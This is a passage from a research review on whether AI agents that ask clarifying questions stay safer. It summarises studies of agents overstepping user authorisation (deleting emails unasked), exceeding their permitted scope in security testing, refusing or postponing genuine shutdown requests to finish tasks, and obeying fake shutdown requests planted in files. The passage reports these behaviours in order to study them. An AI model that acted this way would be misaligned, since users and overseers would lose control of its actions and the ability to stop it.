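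Another summary, Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents*, lists the most common reasons Claude stopped: to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), to gather diagnostic information (21%), and to clarify a vague request (13%). Offering a choice of approaches is quite close to a reward query. These figures show that a widely used agent does ask, but they don't measure how often it failed to ask when it should have.

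Agents may also ask less often than they judge appropriate. Pochampally gave ten models short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. The models then had to carry out some of the same scenarios as tasks, using simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask less often during the tasks, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tasks didn't show the models the proposed action, so part of the drop might come from models choosing a different action that needed no permission.

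### Staying within what the user authorised

An agent can overstep its instructions without doing any obvious damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user who asks only for suggestions about which emails to delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some, all of them promotions.

Zhang and colleagues turned 44 real cases of this kind into 286 tasks and ran them with four models in various configurations, for 6,864 runs. The tools let the agent overstep, but it could always finish the task without doing so. It could also contact a simulated user, who would turn down any proposal that went too far. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 10.5% for the best configuration, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and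 19.1% at high effort).

Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that asking restrains an agent. But the researchers didn't control which agents asked, so the limits may have been clearer in the tasks that prompted questions, or cautious models may both ask more and overstep less. To find out whether asking itself helps, researchers would have to make agents ask in a random half of the runs. Even the agents that asked sometimes took actions that the user would have refused if they had raised them with her.

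*ScopeBench* (2026) examines the same problem in security testing, where an agent may attack only the systems its client has named. It ran each scenario with and without such limits and found that models with very similar abilities differed significantly in how well they stayed within the limits. We therefore can't assume that greater capability alone will keep agents within their authority.

An agent can overstep its authority without seeking power. If it deletes promotional emails without permission, it gains no new options, as it would by giving itself access to another account. Zhang and colleagues counted every unauthorised action, whether or not it gave the agent new options, so we can infer little from a lower rate of overstepping about how much power the agents sought.

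### When somebody tells the agent to stop

Shutdown tests measure something closer to hostility in the sense used here. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work and tests how a model responds. It cites a 2026 paper by Schlatter and colleagues, which found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a task.

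The main experiment ran 63,000 tests, in which seven models each faced six kinds of request at various points in 150 pieces of programming and command-line work. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

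Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without the signature check. In a third set, they planted fake shutdown requests in files that the agent read, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
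| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Most models complied much more often when they could check who was asking. This fits the off-switch game, where a robot has no reason to wait if lightning, rather than a person, operates the switch. A model that can't tell whether a request came from its operator or from text in a file has to choose between ignoring real requests and obeying fake ones. Checking a signature is a way of asking who sent the request, not what that person wants.

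In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish the task first, and one treated a warning about its budget as a reason to work faster. Others may have made a mistake, since 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in these sessions agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

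These tests can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to send the request. They also cover only goals given in the task, not any the model might have picked up in training. More importantly for the claim about asking, nobody varied how often the agents asked about their goals and then measured whether they resisted shutdown or gathered resources.

### A habit of asking or a reason to ask

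An agent trained to ask and one that asks because it is unsure may behave identically in familiar situations, which can be misleading. Pochampally illustrates this with a simple rule that looks for about 30 words and phrases, such as ones that suggest risk, and doesn't measure uncertainty about what the user wants. The rule agreed with human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, though Pochampally wrote it to make this point after seeing the scenarios.

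We can distinguish an agent that weighs the value of an answer from one that reacts to keywords by changing how much the answer matters and leaving everything else the same. The first kind should ask more when a mistake would be serious or permanent. Pochampally used 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature. The keyword rule's decision changed in only 9 pairs, while the models' decisions moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them, so the models were doing more than spotting words. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they went ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points, and the model that agreed most with the annotators didn't respond to the stakes.

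These figures are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs that tested stakes or reversibility also changed something else. In the stakes pairs that changed nothing else, the effect was 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent that weighs the consequences should make the same decision when a change doesn't affect the value of an answer. When Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B went ahead varied by up to 52.5 points, compared with 4.2 for Opus 4.8. Opus therefore behaved more like such an agent, but these tests can't rule out that it had instead learned a good general rule about risky actions.

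REVOIR's results suggest another test, which is whether an agent asks fewer questions when users can easily correct its mistakes. REVOIR asked fewer, as it should have, while the other methods tested on the same small model asked more. But Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking under most methods once it could expect corrections. Researchers could also put the answer somewhere in the agent's files and see whether it still asks, or tell it that the user often answers carelessly and see whether it gives those answers less weight. An agent that asks out of habit would probably keep asking after it had found the answer, and might ignore the user's reply.

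PROUR combines both. It measures its uncertainty to decide whether to ask, and a separate model writes the question. The researchers trained that model by rewarding questions whose answers made the user's true goal easier to identify. Training can therefore teach an agent to ask informative questions, but the safety argument depends on whether the answers then change what the agent does.

Asking out of uncertainty may not be safer than asking out of habit. As with the box of old clothes, a robot that is confident enough about what its owner wants will act without asking. A robot with a firm habit of asking before it gives anything away would ask anyway, and would catch its mistake if it was wrong. But the habit might not cover a situation its developers never thought of, where an agent that recognised its own uncertainty would still have a reason to ask.

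A test that compares the power-seeking of a fixed-reward agent and a reward-uncertain one would need a third agent to separate the effect of asking from the effect of uncertainty. This agent would have a fixed reward but be trained to ask. If both agents that ask took less power than the one that doesn't, the habit of asking would probably be enough to reduce power-seeking. If only the uncertain agent took less power, the reduction would come from its uncertainty.
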